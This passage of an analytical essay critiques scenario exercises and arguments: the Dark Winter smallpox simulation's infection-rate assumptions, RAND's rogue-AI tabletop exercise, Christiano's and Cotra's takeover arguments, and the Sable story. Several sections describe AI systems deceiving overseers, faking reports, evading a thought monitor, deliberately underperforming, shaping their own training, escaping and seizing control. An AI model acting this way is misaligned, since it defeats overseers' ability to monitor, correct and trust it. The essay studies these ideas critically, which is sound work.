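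By 15 December there are 2,000 cases in 15 states, and 300 people have died. Political pressure has widened the vaccination campaign. The three states attacked first have received a million doses each, twelve more have received half a million each, and the military has 1.75 million, which leaves 1.25 million doses. Crowds riot at a vaccination site in Philadelphia, and Texas closes its border with Oklahoma.

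By the last meeting, on 22 December, there have been 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine has run out. A chart shows a projected 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by 6 February. The exercise ends soon after newspapers receive anonymous letters demanding the withdrawal of American forces from Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf and threatening more attacks.

### How many people does each case infect?

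*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) analyses the exercise. According to *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), CIDRAP News' summary of the article, the designers assumed that 3,000 people caught smallpox in three shopping malls and that each infected person would infect ten more. They based the figure of ten on European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973.

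Other researchers soon published lower figures. Gani and Leach (2001) estimated that each case infected between 3.5 and 6 others in historical populations with little immunity. Meltzer and colleagues (2001), in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, assumed three infections per case for their main results and also tested two. A later paper, *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, treats two to five as plausible for historical smallpox.

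Some estimates are closer to the designers' figure. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* uses 6.87, taken from an earlier range of 4.52 to 10.1. So ten is at the high end of the published estimates, but it isn't absurd.

The choice matters a great deal because the rate multiplies the cases in every generation, meaning each round of infection. After 3,000 first cases, the number of new cases in generation *n* is 3,000 × R^*n*, where R is the number of people each case infects. The table applies each rate for three generations after the first cases, with no allowance for vaccination or quarantine slowing the disease along the way:

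| Infections per case | New cases in the third generation | All cases, including the first 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Dark Winter) | 3,000,000 | 3,333,000 |
| 6.87 (the Japanese model) | about 973,000 | about 1,138,000 |
| 6 (top of Gani and Leach's range) | 648,000 | 777,000 |
| 3.5 (bottom of Gani and Leach's range) | about 129,000 | about 179,000 |
| 3 (Meltzer and colleagues) | 81,000 | 120,000 |

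An epidemic that grows tenfold each generation has a growth rate a little over three times that of one that grows threefold, but after three generations it produces 37 times as many new cases. At a death rate of 30%, the epidemic with threefold growth would still kill about 36,000 people. That would be a terrible disaster, but far short of the million deaths on the chart.

The transmission rate can also change. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* examines smallpox in Europe over the same years the designers used. People who brought the disease from abroad infected many more people than later cases did. Quarantine and other controls cut transmission by about 75%. If the first 3,000 cases infected ten people each and every later case infected 2.5, the third generation after them would contain 187,500 new cases.

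A rate taken from the start of an outbreak can therefore be about right for the first round of infection and far too high for the next two. Measuring the start separately still makes sense. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War, concentrates on the spread from the first cases because much of it happens before anyone recognises the disease. But applying the early rate to later rounds wrongly assumes that doctors and officials would do no better once they had recognised it.

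The designers had a partial answer to this. CIDRAP News reports that the experts in the exercise told the players they expected to contain the epidemic. The 3 million cases were a worst case, in which no more vaccine arrived and nobody could carry out systematic containment. Substituting the European rate for controlled outbreaks removes those conditions as well as changing the number.

The condition is easy to miss in the script, where the chart is titled "Projected Smallpox Cases". A speaking note calls the numbers "highly speculative". The condition also conflicts with what the players heard at the same meeting, that drug companies could begin supplying 12 million doses of vaccine a month in four or five weeks, between 19 and 26 January. On the chart, cases rise from 300,000 to 3 million between 20 January and 6 February. Many of those people would have caught smallpox before the vaccine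 reached them, but cases would rise that much only if the vaccine came late or did little good.

Other figures in the script are inconsistent. The first briefing says that a single case historically infected 13 to 20 others, which would give between 6.6 million and 24 million new cases in the third generation instead of 3 million. The speaking notes for the chart put the 30,000 and 300,000 totals six days earlier than the chart does. The dates make little difference to the argument, but the higher infection rate may have mattered more, since the players heard it just before they decided how to use the vaccine.

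### Which findings survive a lower rate

The events the players faced depend much less on the rate than the final chart does. Of the 16,000 cases on 22 December, at most 3,000 came directly from the attack. The other 13,000 or so require only about 4.3 new infections for each of those initial cases, which is within Gani and Leach's range. With a rate of three, there would have been 12,000 cases by the end of that generation. The players would have had somewhat more time but faced a similar crisis.

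The confusion over authority would remain after almost any change to the rate. Keating told the Council that he and the other governors would not let it "make our states leper colonies". The lawyers' briefing for the attorney general said that the health secretary could issue rules on quarantine across state lines but had not issued any. Congress or the department could look into that gap without believing that a smallpox attack would happen, much as the team in Klein's premortem could check its slow algorithm.

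The finding of a vaccine shortage also holds, because the stock had nearly run out before anyone could observe how many people each case infected. In the script, states and the military had received 10.75 million of the 12 million doses by 15 December. All 2,000 cases up to then came from the original attack, and the second generation of cases was not due until about 20 December. Fear of rapid spread did, however, help to empty the stock.

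Meltzer and colleagues report that health workers in 14 past outbreaks vaccinated a median of 2,155 people per case, which gives a rough way to estimate how many doses a more careful campaign would have used. At that ratio, an attack that infected 100 people and led to 4,200 cases would need about 9 million doses. If each case infected two others, the same attack would cause 1,548 cases and need about 3.3 million. So 12 million doses could have been enough for a small attack, but the ratio varied so much between outbreaks that 4,200 cases could have required more than 29 million.

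Dark Winter began with thirty times as many infected people. Multiplying the smaller estimate by thirty gives 100 million doses. This scaling is crude, because in a large epidemic the same vaccination would protect many patients' contacts at once, but the gap is large enough that the finding holds. The finding would fail if both the infection rate and the size of the attack were lower.

The strain on hospitals depends only partly on the infection rate. The briefers doubted that hospitals could sustain even a 10% rise in demand. Frightened people who didn't have smallpox could cause that rise on their own, and nurses might stay at home, so hospitals could run short of beds and staff even if each case infected fewer than ten people. The infection rate would affect how long the shortage lasted.

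Dark Winter cannot establish how large a smallpox epidemic would be. The claim that an attack could kill a million Americans depends on cases multiplying tenfold in each of several generations, and on containment and vaccination failing. The exercise provides no evidence for these assumptions, because its designers chose them.

The designers have responded to such criticism by saying that they were not making a prediction. O'Toole and colleagues wrote that their assumptions "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models". The Center for Health Security now introduces the exercise with a notice that the inputs for modelling its impact were fictional. The Center also points out that smallpox has never broken out in a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as today's, so the historical rates might be too low.

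This is a fair defence of the findings about authority and supply, which don't need an accurate model, but not of the death toll. If the inputs were fictional, so are the million deaths, and if the rate came from European records, people can object that the records were misread. The remark about modern populations is a reason to think the true rate could be higher or lower, since people today also have better hospitals and faster communications.

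Changing the rate can't reveal what the designers left out. The anthropologist Barrett objects to the designers' use of the 1972 smallpox outbreak in Yugoslavia. The outbreak mainly affected marginalised Kosovan Albanians, and health officials struggled to control it partly because these communities had little public health infrastructure. Dark Winter concentrated on violence and its immediate management. Players who never hear about clinics in poor districts are unlikely to ask for more of them. If they don't, the list of findings will look complete despite that omission.

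The exercise also did not show how likely an attack was. In *Unprepared*, Lakoff describes Dark Winter as a teaching tool that advocates of biodefence used to convince officials of a threat whose likelihood was "difficult if not impossible to assess". According to the magazine Pitt Med, few people who heard of the exercise that summer were very alarmed. After the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing. The attacks may have been a reason to think terrorism more likely, but the tapes, unchanged since June, added no evidence of that.

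### Robot Insurgency, 2025

RAND, an American research organisation, used a similar method for AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each run had different players and lasted two hours. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience, but only one of the 12 in the third did.

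The players act as the Principals Committee, the Council's cabinet-level group, and advise the president. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

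This is close to the weakest version of the premise, in which particular AI systems are misaligned. The designers do not assume that alignment is impossible or even that the agents are superintelligent. But they make other strong assumptions, most importantly that the agents have already spread almost everywhere by the time the government identifies them.

Not knowing who was responsible caused the players the most trouble. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, if China had launched the attack, but they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. Because a government can hardly do both, they asked for a way to analyse AI systems and trace attacks quickly. Many noted that private companies employ most of the people who could do this.

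They also lacked a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, and did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. They wanted backups for services such as finance and health care. Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to organise a response, so they would need separate, secure communications. Where players discussed the public's role, some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others thought this would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

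The first turn tests the players' responses without assuming a rogue AI. The attackers at that stage might be a foreign government, terrorists or an AI, and the players looked for "no-regret" responses that made sense in every case. They settled on stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and plans for neutralising dangerous robots and vehicles. The request for faster attribution is also a no-regret response, since it is most useful when nobody knows the cause.

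Other requests make sense only if an AI is out of control. They include a means of counterattacking it, some understanding of its motives, and a private channel to China set up in advance for this kind of emergency. Someone who thinks a rogue AI is very unlikely might still want the channel, because talking takes little effort. Deciding whether to mandate off switches in millions of products does require some estimate of the danger, because they would cost much more than a channel and players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights.

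Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, which Smith and colleagues attribute to how far the AI had spread in the scenario. That spread has much the same role as the tenfold infection rate in Dark Winter. If the designers had confined the agents to two data centres, the players would probably have been more hopeful, but they would have learned nothing new about real AI systems in either case.

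The report calls AGI hypothetical, describes the potential for it as "technically credible but uncertain", and gives no probability for a loss of control. RAND's team says it chose the scenario because people often describe the possible harm as very large, even though it is unclear what form the risk would take. The team also says it will need many more runs before it can judge which policies are best.

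The evidence is also weaker than it looks in a list of findings. Notetakers recorded both what players asked for and what the discussion seemed to imply they needed, and RAND's analysts then picked out the important points. The scenario changed slightly between runs, which makes the runs harder to compare. A player's request for a capability also doesn't show that anyone can build it or that it would work. The team plans to give future players some of what earlier players wanted, such as rapid attribution, and see whether it helps, which would be a much better test than asking them.

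RAND has continued this approach in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

### Options against a rogue AI

The players wanted a way to fight back but weren't sure what would work. A month after the report appeared, Vermeer (2025), one of the exercise's designers, addressed part of that question in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He defines a rogue AI as one that operates outside human control and in ways its developers or users did not intend. He considers only the most extreme case, an AI that has spread or will probably spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. He also assumes that the United States must act alone and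 at short notice.

He examines three options: nuclear explosions at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or remove it from infected machines. He concludes that none is likely to be reliable. The pulse might harm people more than the AI, the internet has too many alternative routes, and an AI strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

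His objections depend to different degrees on how capable the AI is. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike however capable it was. His doubts about the internet shutdown depend more on its capability, because he expects a very capable AI to find its own ways to communicate. A less capable one might depend on the same services that people use. The study includes no estimate of how capable a real system would be.

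Vermeer's result also depends on what he leaves out. He excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he thinks such measures are probably critical to an overall strategy. His finding therefore covers only three drastic options for one country acting in a hurry. He recognises this, and his second conclusion is that governments would have more choices if they had planned together beforehand.

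Vermeer's third conclusion is that prevention is important because there would probably be no effective tools for stopping such a catastrophe once it began. This is reasonable if nobody could stop it, but it doesn't establish which form of prevention is worth its drawbacks. Vermeer lists alignment research, AI guardrails and shutting down development as examples, and says he has not compared them.

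### What past outbreaks can check

Neither exercise establishes how likely its crisis is. There had been no smallpox terrorism from which to calculate the chance of an attack in 2002, but outbreaks of the disease had been recorded for a long time. Two years before Dark Winter, the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) reported that in places where smallpox was not established, it had spread mainly to close family members. Critics could compare the designers' rate of spread with past outbreaks and argue about vaccination, hospitals and quarantine. They didn't agree on one number, but the records narrowed the range enough to show that the death toll was much less certain than the shortage of vaccine.

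Nobody can check assumptions about superintelligence against historical records, because no superintelligent system has existed. Today's AI agents provide some evidence about how weaker systems behave, and cybersecurity specialists know a good deal about how ordinary malicious software spreads. But people disagree about how far either applies to a system that is better than humans at finding new routes. Girven, in a post about RAND's exercises, calls the whole policy field "still largely speculative". If one designer has a rogue AI take over the world's networks in a week and another has engineers contain it in an afternoon, we have no equivalent of the European smallpox records to show which is closer to the truth.

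Planners can look for measures that work across many settings. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues that national security leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects. That is a good argument for tested backups and secure communications, which would also help against a foreign cyberattack. The argument is weaker for measures that are useful only against a superintelligent enemy, because their value depends on settings that nobody can check.

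## Two earlier arguments: a failure that is assumed and a failure that is derived

The AI agents in RAND's exercise had escaped human control because the designers decided they would. To judge whether real systems would do the same, we need an argument that starts with how companies train them. Two texts written before the release of ChatGPT show the difference. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano assumed that alignment would fail and described what might happen next. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that alignment would probably fail under certain assumptions about an AI company and its training method. Cotra names Christiano as the biggest influence on her views about alignment, so the two texts aren't independent opinions.

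### Christiano's story

Christiano (2021) begins *Another (outer) alignment failure story* by listing how the story differs from what he expects. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. Inner alignment is also a surprisingly small problem. Inner alignment means that a system pursues the objective its developers trained it on. Outer alignment means that the developers chose the right objective. The systems in the story pursue their training objective, but it only approximates what people want.

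He guesses that the story is at the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these points, meaning he sees perhaps a 10–20% chance that the world is at least that far from his expectations on a given point. Even three such conditions, if independent, would all hold only 0.1% to 0.8% of the time. They aren't independent, since harder alignment makes a worse outcome more likely, but the story was plainly not a forecast.

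Christiano's story assumes that alignment isn't solved in time. He thinks people and AI systems in such a world would be doing a huge amount of alignment work, but he leaves this work out of the plot. He sees "a reasonable chance that alignment just isn't very tractable", in which case the work might not change the ending.

At the start, machine learning systems run factories, invest money, design drones and help write new software. People get rich from the boom and still roughly understand it. Before long they can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge the systems by results. Shareholders get paid, and cities stay safe in war games.

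Some of the results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the messages from it. People fix these problems by penalising a system whenever they later discover a fraud, and by adding cameras, audits and sensors. The systems learn to avoid anything that might look wrong later.

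The fixes work as long as people can follow what is going on. Christiano tells a similar story in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* and explains why people might lose this ability. There would be a great many AI systems, they would think quickly, and each would have seen far more data about its field than any human. AI systems might even take over the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it.

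People could still shut everything down at this stage, but a country that did so alone would fall behind militarily. Most people are also healthier and happier than before. People train watchdog systems to raise alarms, but the watchdogs can always find something frightening, and everyone stops listening. Finally the machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres and fill the records with good news forever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, leaving humans dead or powerless.

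In effect, people had trained the systems to ensure that nobody reported a problem. While people could check the reports, the best way to ensure this was usually to prevent problems. Once people could no longer check, faking the reports worked just as well.

Christiano lists several ways to change the story. An AI system might care only about the data going into its own training, or it might have some unrelated goal and behave well during training to gain power later. He thinks either change would usually bring failure sooner, and that there would be more technical ways to avoid it, though adding sensors would help much less. He also doubts that society would be as competent as it is in the story, and imagines a version in which AI systems commit fraud and theft everywhere until civilisation collapses.

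He thinks the speed of change matters a great deal. The story takes about three years to go from a somewhat strange world to one beyond human understanding, which feels a bit fast to him. He guesses it would take between three and thirty years. A much slower change would be less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

The story is a good answer to someone who thinks that misaligned AI would have to reveal itself through a visible disaster, or that it could harm only a careless society. It gives no reason to think that alignment will fail, and Christiano doesn't claim otherwise.

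In a December 2021 podcast interview (Filan and Christiano, 2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If he knew that people would "definitely mess up alignment maximally", he would expect a loss close to 100%. The story concerns the second case, so a reader who took it as his overall view would overstate his pessimism five- to tenfold.

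### Cotra's assumptions

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, sets out to show that a takeover, meaning a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems, is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

1. AI companies race forward. They train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before the models could defeat all of humanity.
2. A method she calls "human feedback on diverse tasks" is enough to produce models that can advance science on their own. Companies need only larger models and harder tasks.
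3. Companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

Cotra finds the second assumption plausible, though she doesn't defend it. She makes the other two to give a clear starting point, not because she believes them. She had noticed that conversations about takeover tended to turn into arguments about how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to know first what would happen if people did very little.

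Her colleague Holden Karnofsky makes the same claim more simply in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. He argues that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely without specific countermeasures.

Cotra assumes that nobody takes serious precautions, but her conclusion goes beyond that assumption. Many researchers thought that ordinary safety training could probably prevent a takeover, and that companies would train out dangerous behaviour in the same way as offensive language. Cotra concludes otherwise. If everyone had already agreed that such training could not prevent a takeover, it would be fair to call her argument circular.

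It is also much stronger than her overall view. In the comments on *Without specific countermeasures*, she puts the probability of doom from AI at about 25%. If a takeover counts as doom, she can't have thought all three assumptions were more likely than not to hold together, because a chance above 50% that they hold, multiplied by a chance above 50% of takeover if they do, is more than 25%.

### From human feedback to a takeover

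Cotra presents the argument as a story about one company, Magma, and one model, Alex. She considers this exact story very unlikely but expects the reasoning to apply to more realistic cases. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text and video, and then to imitate people using computers. It then practises a wide range of tasks by reinforcement learning. Each attempt receives a score, called a reward, often from human judges, and gradient descent adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

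The argument continues like this:

1. Alex becomes good at understanding the world and making creative plans. Magma wants this, and Cotra assumes that the training achieves it.
2. Alex comes to understand its own situation, including the fact that it is a model in training and what its judges believe and like. Magma wants Alex to do AI research, which would be hard without understanding how such models work.
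3. Alex learns to do whatever earns the most reward. This includes appearing honest and safe, and ignoring what its trainers intended whenever that would earn more. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".
4. Magma puts Alex to work, perhaps as millions of copies. They speed up research so much that people lose track of it and can reward them only for crude results, such as rising profits.
5. Taking control becomes a better way for the copies to get what they want than continuing to please people, and they attempt it once they expect to succeed.

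Misalignment enters at the third step, which Cotra bases on the fact that human judges make mistakes. An AI trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would have earned more reward by denying, or at least softening, the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra expects Magma's staff to have blind spots too.

A little algebra shows why rare mistakes might be enough. Suppose an honest model and one that plays the training game earn the same reward on most tasks. On a fraction *q* of tasks, the judges prefer a misleading answer, and an honest one loses an amount *d*. The model that plays the game then earns more by an average of

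*q* × *d* per task

If *q* is 0.02 and *d* is 0.5, both invented values, the difference is 0.01. That is small, but it always has the same sign, and gradient descent can act on it over a very large number of tasks.

Ordinary safety measures reduce *q* without bringing it to zero. Magma could hire better-informed judges, but Alex could still exploit whatever the best available judges don't know. Magma could also stage temptations, such as an apparent chance to hack the scoring system, and punish Alex for taking them. This would make Alex more cautious, but if Alex learned things from its research that no human knew, it could recognise some opportunities that Magma could not have staged. Even if *q* did reach zero, the two strategies would earn the same reward, so the rewards would not favour honesty.

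None of this would be catastrophic while Alex stayed in the laboratory. Cotra points out that employees and politicians distort the truth a little to please people all the time. The danger comes in the fifth step. Magma can't give Alex the maximum reward every time, because Alex would then have nothing to improve on. Alex could get the maximum by seizing the computers that record its rewards, or the people who enter them, and fighting off anyone who tried to take back control. If Magma caught an early attempt and punished it, Cotra thinks Alex would mostly learn to wait for a better opportunity.

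She concludes that a particular system would probably be misaligned, which is the first version of the premise. She doesn't think that avoiding a takeover is inherently extremely difficult, and she isn't confident even in her narrow claim.

### Objections to the steps

Someone who thinks developers will solve alignment has little to dispute in Christiano's story, because he assumed that they wouldn't. To dispute Cotra's conclusion, the same person has to reject one of her assumptions or find a weak step in her reasoning. One commenter doubted that large technology companies would deploy a model so freely, given their fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. If the commenter is right, her conclusion doesn't apply to those companies, but it might still be true of a company that did race ahead. An objection to a step in her reasoning is more serious, because it could show that takeover is unlikely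 even if all three assumptions hold.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, questioned the third step. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes his thesis that agents trained in this way will not come to "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". In his view, reward shapes how a system thinks, but the system doesn't necessarily want it. He pointed out that neuroscientists know they could get more reward by stimulating their own brains, but don't.

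Cotra replied that she was agnostic about what Alex would want. Her claim was about behaviour, because training favours models that work out how to get the most reward, whatever their motives. Turner's example shows that a learner can know how to get more reward without pursuing it. But Cotra's fifth step doesn't depend on Alex wanting reward, because a system with almost any other aim would also be freer to pursue that aim if people could no longer retrain it. This part is looser than the part about reward, since a system with modest or short-term aims might have little use for control of the world.

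Peter McCluskey raised a related doubt. He expected training to make Alex care mainly about near-term results, especially if Magma was in a hurry. Cotra answered that Magma could give a quick reward at first and correct it later, once it knew how well a plan had worked. A model trained this way would learn to care about the corrected reward. McCluskey accepted that this might make the model consider results months ahead, which he thought was "somewhat close" to what a major danger would require.

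A pseudonymous commenter, Not Relevant, suggested that Alex would learn good habits before it understood its situation, and that these habits would keep working well enough that training would not change them. Cotra disagreed, arguing that in nearly every complex task a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being a little less than fully frank. The commenter found this fairly convincing, but still wondered whether reward-seeking would replace the earlier habits or only exist alongside them. Cotra's argument works only if reward-seeking is strong enough to override those habits when the two conflict.

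Cotra had anticipated two similar objections: that honesty might be simpler for a model to learn than deception, and that Alex might learn early on to dislike cheating, much as children learn not to steal. She accepted that simplicity could matter if honesty earned almost as much reward, but she expected it to earn significantly less. She also doubted that an early dislike of cheating would last if cheating kept increasing Alex's reward. Both replies depend on the size of the gap in reward, which she did not measure.

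Since 2025, companies have also relied much more on rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests, and AI models do some of the judging that Cotra expected people to do. Her method allowed for some automated rewards, and she noted that many researchers considered fully automated ones riskier than human feedback. The change weakens her examples about human judges more than the argument itself, because a model can also earn reward by exploiting a badly written test.

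Cotra had described one kind of experiment that would change her mind, though a commenter called Shiroe complained that hardly any seemed able to. Researchers would train a model with rewards for using some ability, such as approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it would do some other specific thing instead. If they could do this often and in different settings, she would take more seriously the idea that training might favour honesty even when deception earned more reward.

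Ordinary safety tests are less informative. Researchers will find less and less bad behaviour if safety training works, but also if models learn to recognise the tests and behave well in them. If good results are about equally likely either way, they should hardly change anyone's estimate of which explanation is right.

Cotra also thought the models of 2022 understood too little about their situation to play the training game, so she could learn only a limited amount from experiments on them. By 2026 there was more to study, and she helped the AI evaluation group METR and Redwood Research investigate agents that had developed a "universal cheat".

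## The Sable story and the charge of circularity

Christiano assumed that alignment would fail, and Cotra argued that under certain conditions it would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, do both in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that a superintelligence would be misaligned, then tell a story in which a misaligned AI called Sable kills everyone. Critics say the story is vivid enough to make readers forget how much of it the writers assumed.

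### The three parts of the book

The thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, summarises the argument of Part I roughly like this:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. An algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read those numbers and tell how the system will behave.
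2. Training a system to succeed makes it act as if it wants to succeed, much as a chess engine defends its queen.
3. What the system ends up pursuing need not match what its developers trained it for. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, but people crave ice cream and Doritos.
4. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little reason to keep humans around, and it would win any conflict with them.

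Part I also features an imaginary chatbot called Mink, which its makers trained to keep users chatting. According to Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten, Part I describes several versions of what a superintelligent Mink might do. If nothing had gone wrong in training, it would cage people and make them chat all day. With a minor complication, it would prefer artificial chat partners and kill the real ones. With a slightly bigger complication, it would prefer to receive strings of nonsense text. Every version would tell its makers that it wanted to have good chats with people, so they wouldn't know which version they had.

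Part II, chapters seven to nine, tells the Sable story. Part III begins with two chapters on why existing plans to make AI safe will fail, and then calls for an international halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore make the case for the premise in Part I, where they argue that a particular system would be misaligned, and in the opening chapters of Part III, where they argue that developers won't learn to prevent this in time. They don't claim that alignment is impossible. In their story, Sable solves it to make sure that any smarter successor will share its goals.

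### What happens to Sable

A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and sets it to work overnight on hard mathematics problems, using 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape or improve itself, and a smaller AI monitors its thoughts. During the night, Sable's way of thinking changes so much that the monitor no longer recognises forbidden thoughts. Sable forms a plan. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but solves only a few easier problems to avoid attention. It also words its reasoning so that Galvanic's next round of training will preserve its new aims.

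Galvanic then releases a weaker version to the public. Some copies contact each other, steal the full model and run it on rented computers where nobody is watching. Sable steals cryptocurrency, recruits human helpers and sabotages rival companies. It still needs people to maintain the data centres, so it doesn't kill everyone at once. It releases a virus that seems to cause a mild cold but later gives people cancer. Governments and companies hand over huge amounts of computing power in the hope of a cure. Eventually Sable has enough to make itself superintelligent and no longer needs people. It kills them directly, or its industry heats the planet until they die.

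Yudkowsky and Soares say the Sable story isn't a prediction. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they explain that each choice in a story may look plausible by itself, but after only a few choices the whole path becomes very unlikely. If a story contains twenty choices and each has an 80% chance of being right (an invented figure), the chance that all are right is about 1%. They also acknowledge that stories can be compelling "in ways that dry reason cannot", and say that a longer book would have explored several scenarios.

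Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident about the ending than about the steps leading to it, because they think many paths lead there. In AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the "easy call" is that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. This is a reasonable kind of claim. An amateur who plays a chess engine can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves. But the amateur is sure because people have played many games against chess engines. One imaginary game, however detailed, wouldn't justify that confidence, so the case for Sable's victory has to come from the other parts of the book.

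### What the writers fixed

The website also answers readers' questions about Part II, including why the writers made the choices they did:

| | What the story fixes | The writers' comment |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Sable acquires aims that Galvanic didn't intend | AI is liable to have weird and unintended preferences |
| Abilities | Sable has a long-term memory, reasons in numbers instead of words, and gets smarter the more chips it uses | The setup is plausible and easy to write |
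| The company | Galvanic takes precautions, but not enough of them | The precautions give Sable a challenge, and the lack of more is partly realism |
| Rivals | No other AI is as smart as Sable | This is partly realism |
| Everyone else | Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague | If the story started later, one could hope for a better-prepared world |

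Kraus finds the last row the hardest to believe. By the time an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, he argues, people would have seen years of AI-related disruption, and some would surely wonder whether an AI was behind a strange plague. He also complains that Galvanic does no real safety testing. That is a little harsh, since Galvanic checked half a dozen tricks for preventing escape on its earlier models. But it could not know what this model would be able to do, and it released a version to the public anyway.

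A retelling of the Sable story gives some idea of which abilities the plot needs. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and their own version lists the changes made for a 40-minute video, some to save time and others to keep Sable closer to current AI systems. In the video, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, and retrains itself directly. It lacks the original's long-term memory and ability to solve the Riemann hypothesis, but the story still ends in disaster. AI in Context concludes that a dangerous situation might not require any major new architecture, only more capable versions of existing systems.

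Readers who reject the book's story because no AI reasons in numbers or thinks with 200,000 chips at once can now consider the video's version, which has neither feature. The video shows that the plot can work without them, but it is weaker evidence about the real world, because the video makers were free to adjust everything else until the plot worked again. An AI that reasons in words is easier to monitor, so the new plot relies more on people failing to read or understand those words. It also needs separate copies of the AI to cooperate. Collier, one of the book's sharpest critics, reviewed it for Asterisk magazine in *More Was Possible*. In a later online exchange, she asked why all the copies of Sable should share exactly the same goals throughout the takeover, which is harder to explain when there are many separate copies.

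The retelling keeps Sable's unintended goals because the story depends on them. If Sable had the goals Galvanic intended, it would hand in its mathematics in the morning and the story would end there.

### The charge

Yudkowsky and Soares don't infer that AI will be misaligned from the assumption that Sable is, so the simplest charge of circularity doesn't apply to them. A stronger version of the charge is that the story makes its premise feel true without giving evidence for it. Imagine someone who finishes Part I of the book unsure whether a superintelligence would be misaligned, then reads three chapters in which Sable deceives its makers. By Part III they agree to a halt because they are certain of misalignment, as if Part I had proved it, though they have learned nothing new about real AI systems since they were undecided.

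The experiments on imagined outcomes suggest that this could easily happen, even to readers who know the story is invented, so the writers' warnings may not be enough. A reviewer on Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, complains that the writers "frequently resort to fairy tales, parables, and science fiction". The reviewer finds this mostly plausible on its face, and accepts that claims about a technology nobody has built are hard to support firmly.

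Collier makes a more precise objection in the same exchange. In the story, the precautions that contained earlier AI systems are "clever tricks" that fail once Sable is smart enough. The book calls such tricks shallow and the AI's capabilities deep. If we accept those words, it follows that the tricks will fail, but Collier says that this is "just a decision about how to use adjectives". Calling an execution a murder in an argument about whether executions are wrong has the same fault. Whether a particular precaution would stop a particular AI depends on the details of both, and the story assumes the answer in how it describes them.

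Alexander objects to parallel scaling, the book's name for a new technique that lets Sable get smarter with more chips. He worked on AI 2027, another AI scenario, and doesn't object to the genre. Many people who worry about AI expect several competing systems to improve gradually over years, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect one system to become dangerous very suddenly, and parallel scaling makes this happen in their story. If they think the technique is likely, Alexander wants them to argue for it. Otherwise, he sees no reason to include it "besides to rig the game in their favor".

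A reviewer in Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* makes a different complaint, that there is "really no way to disprove it". Being impossible to disprove would be a problem even if the book contained no circular reasoning.

### Which premises the story supports

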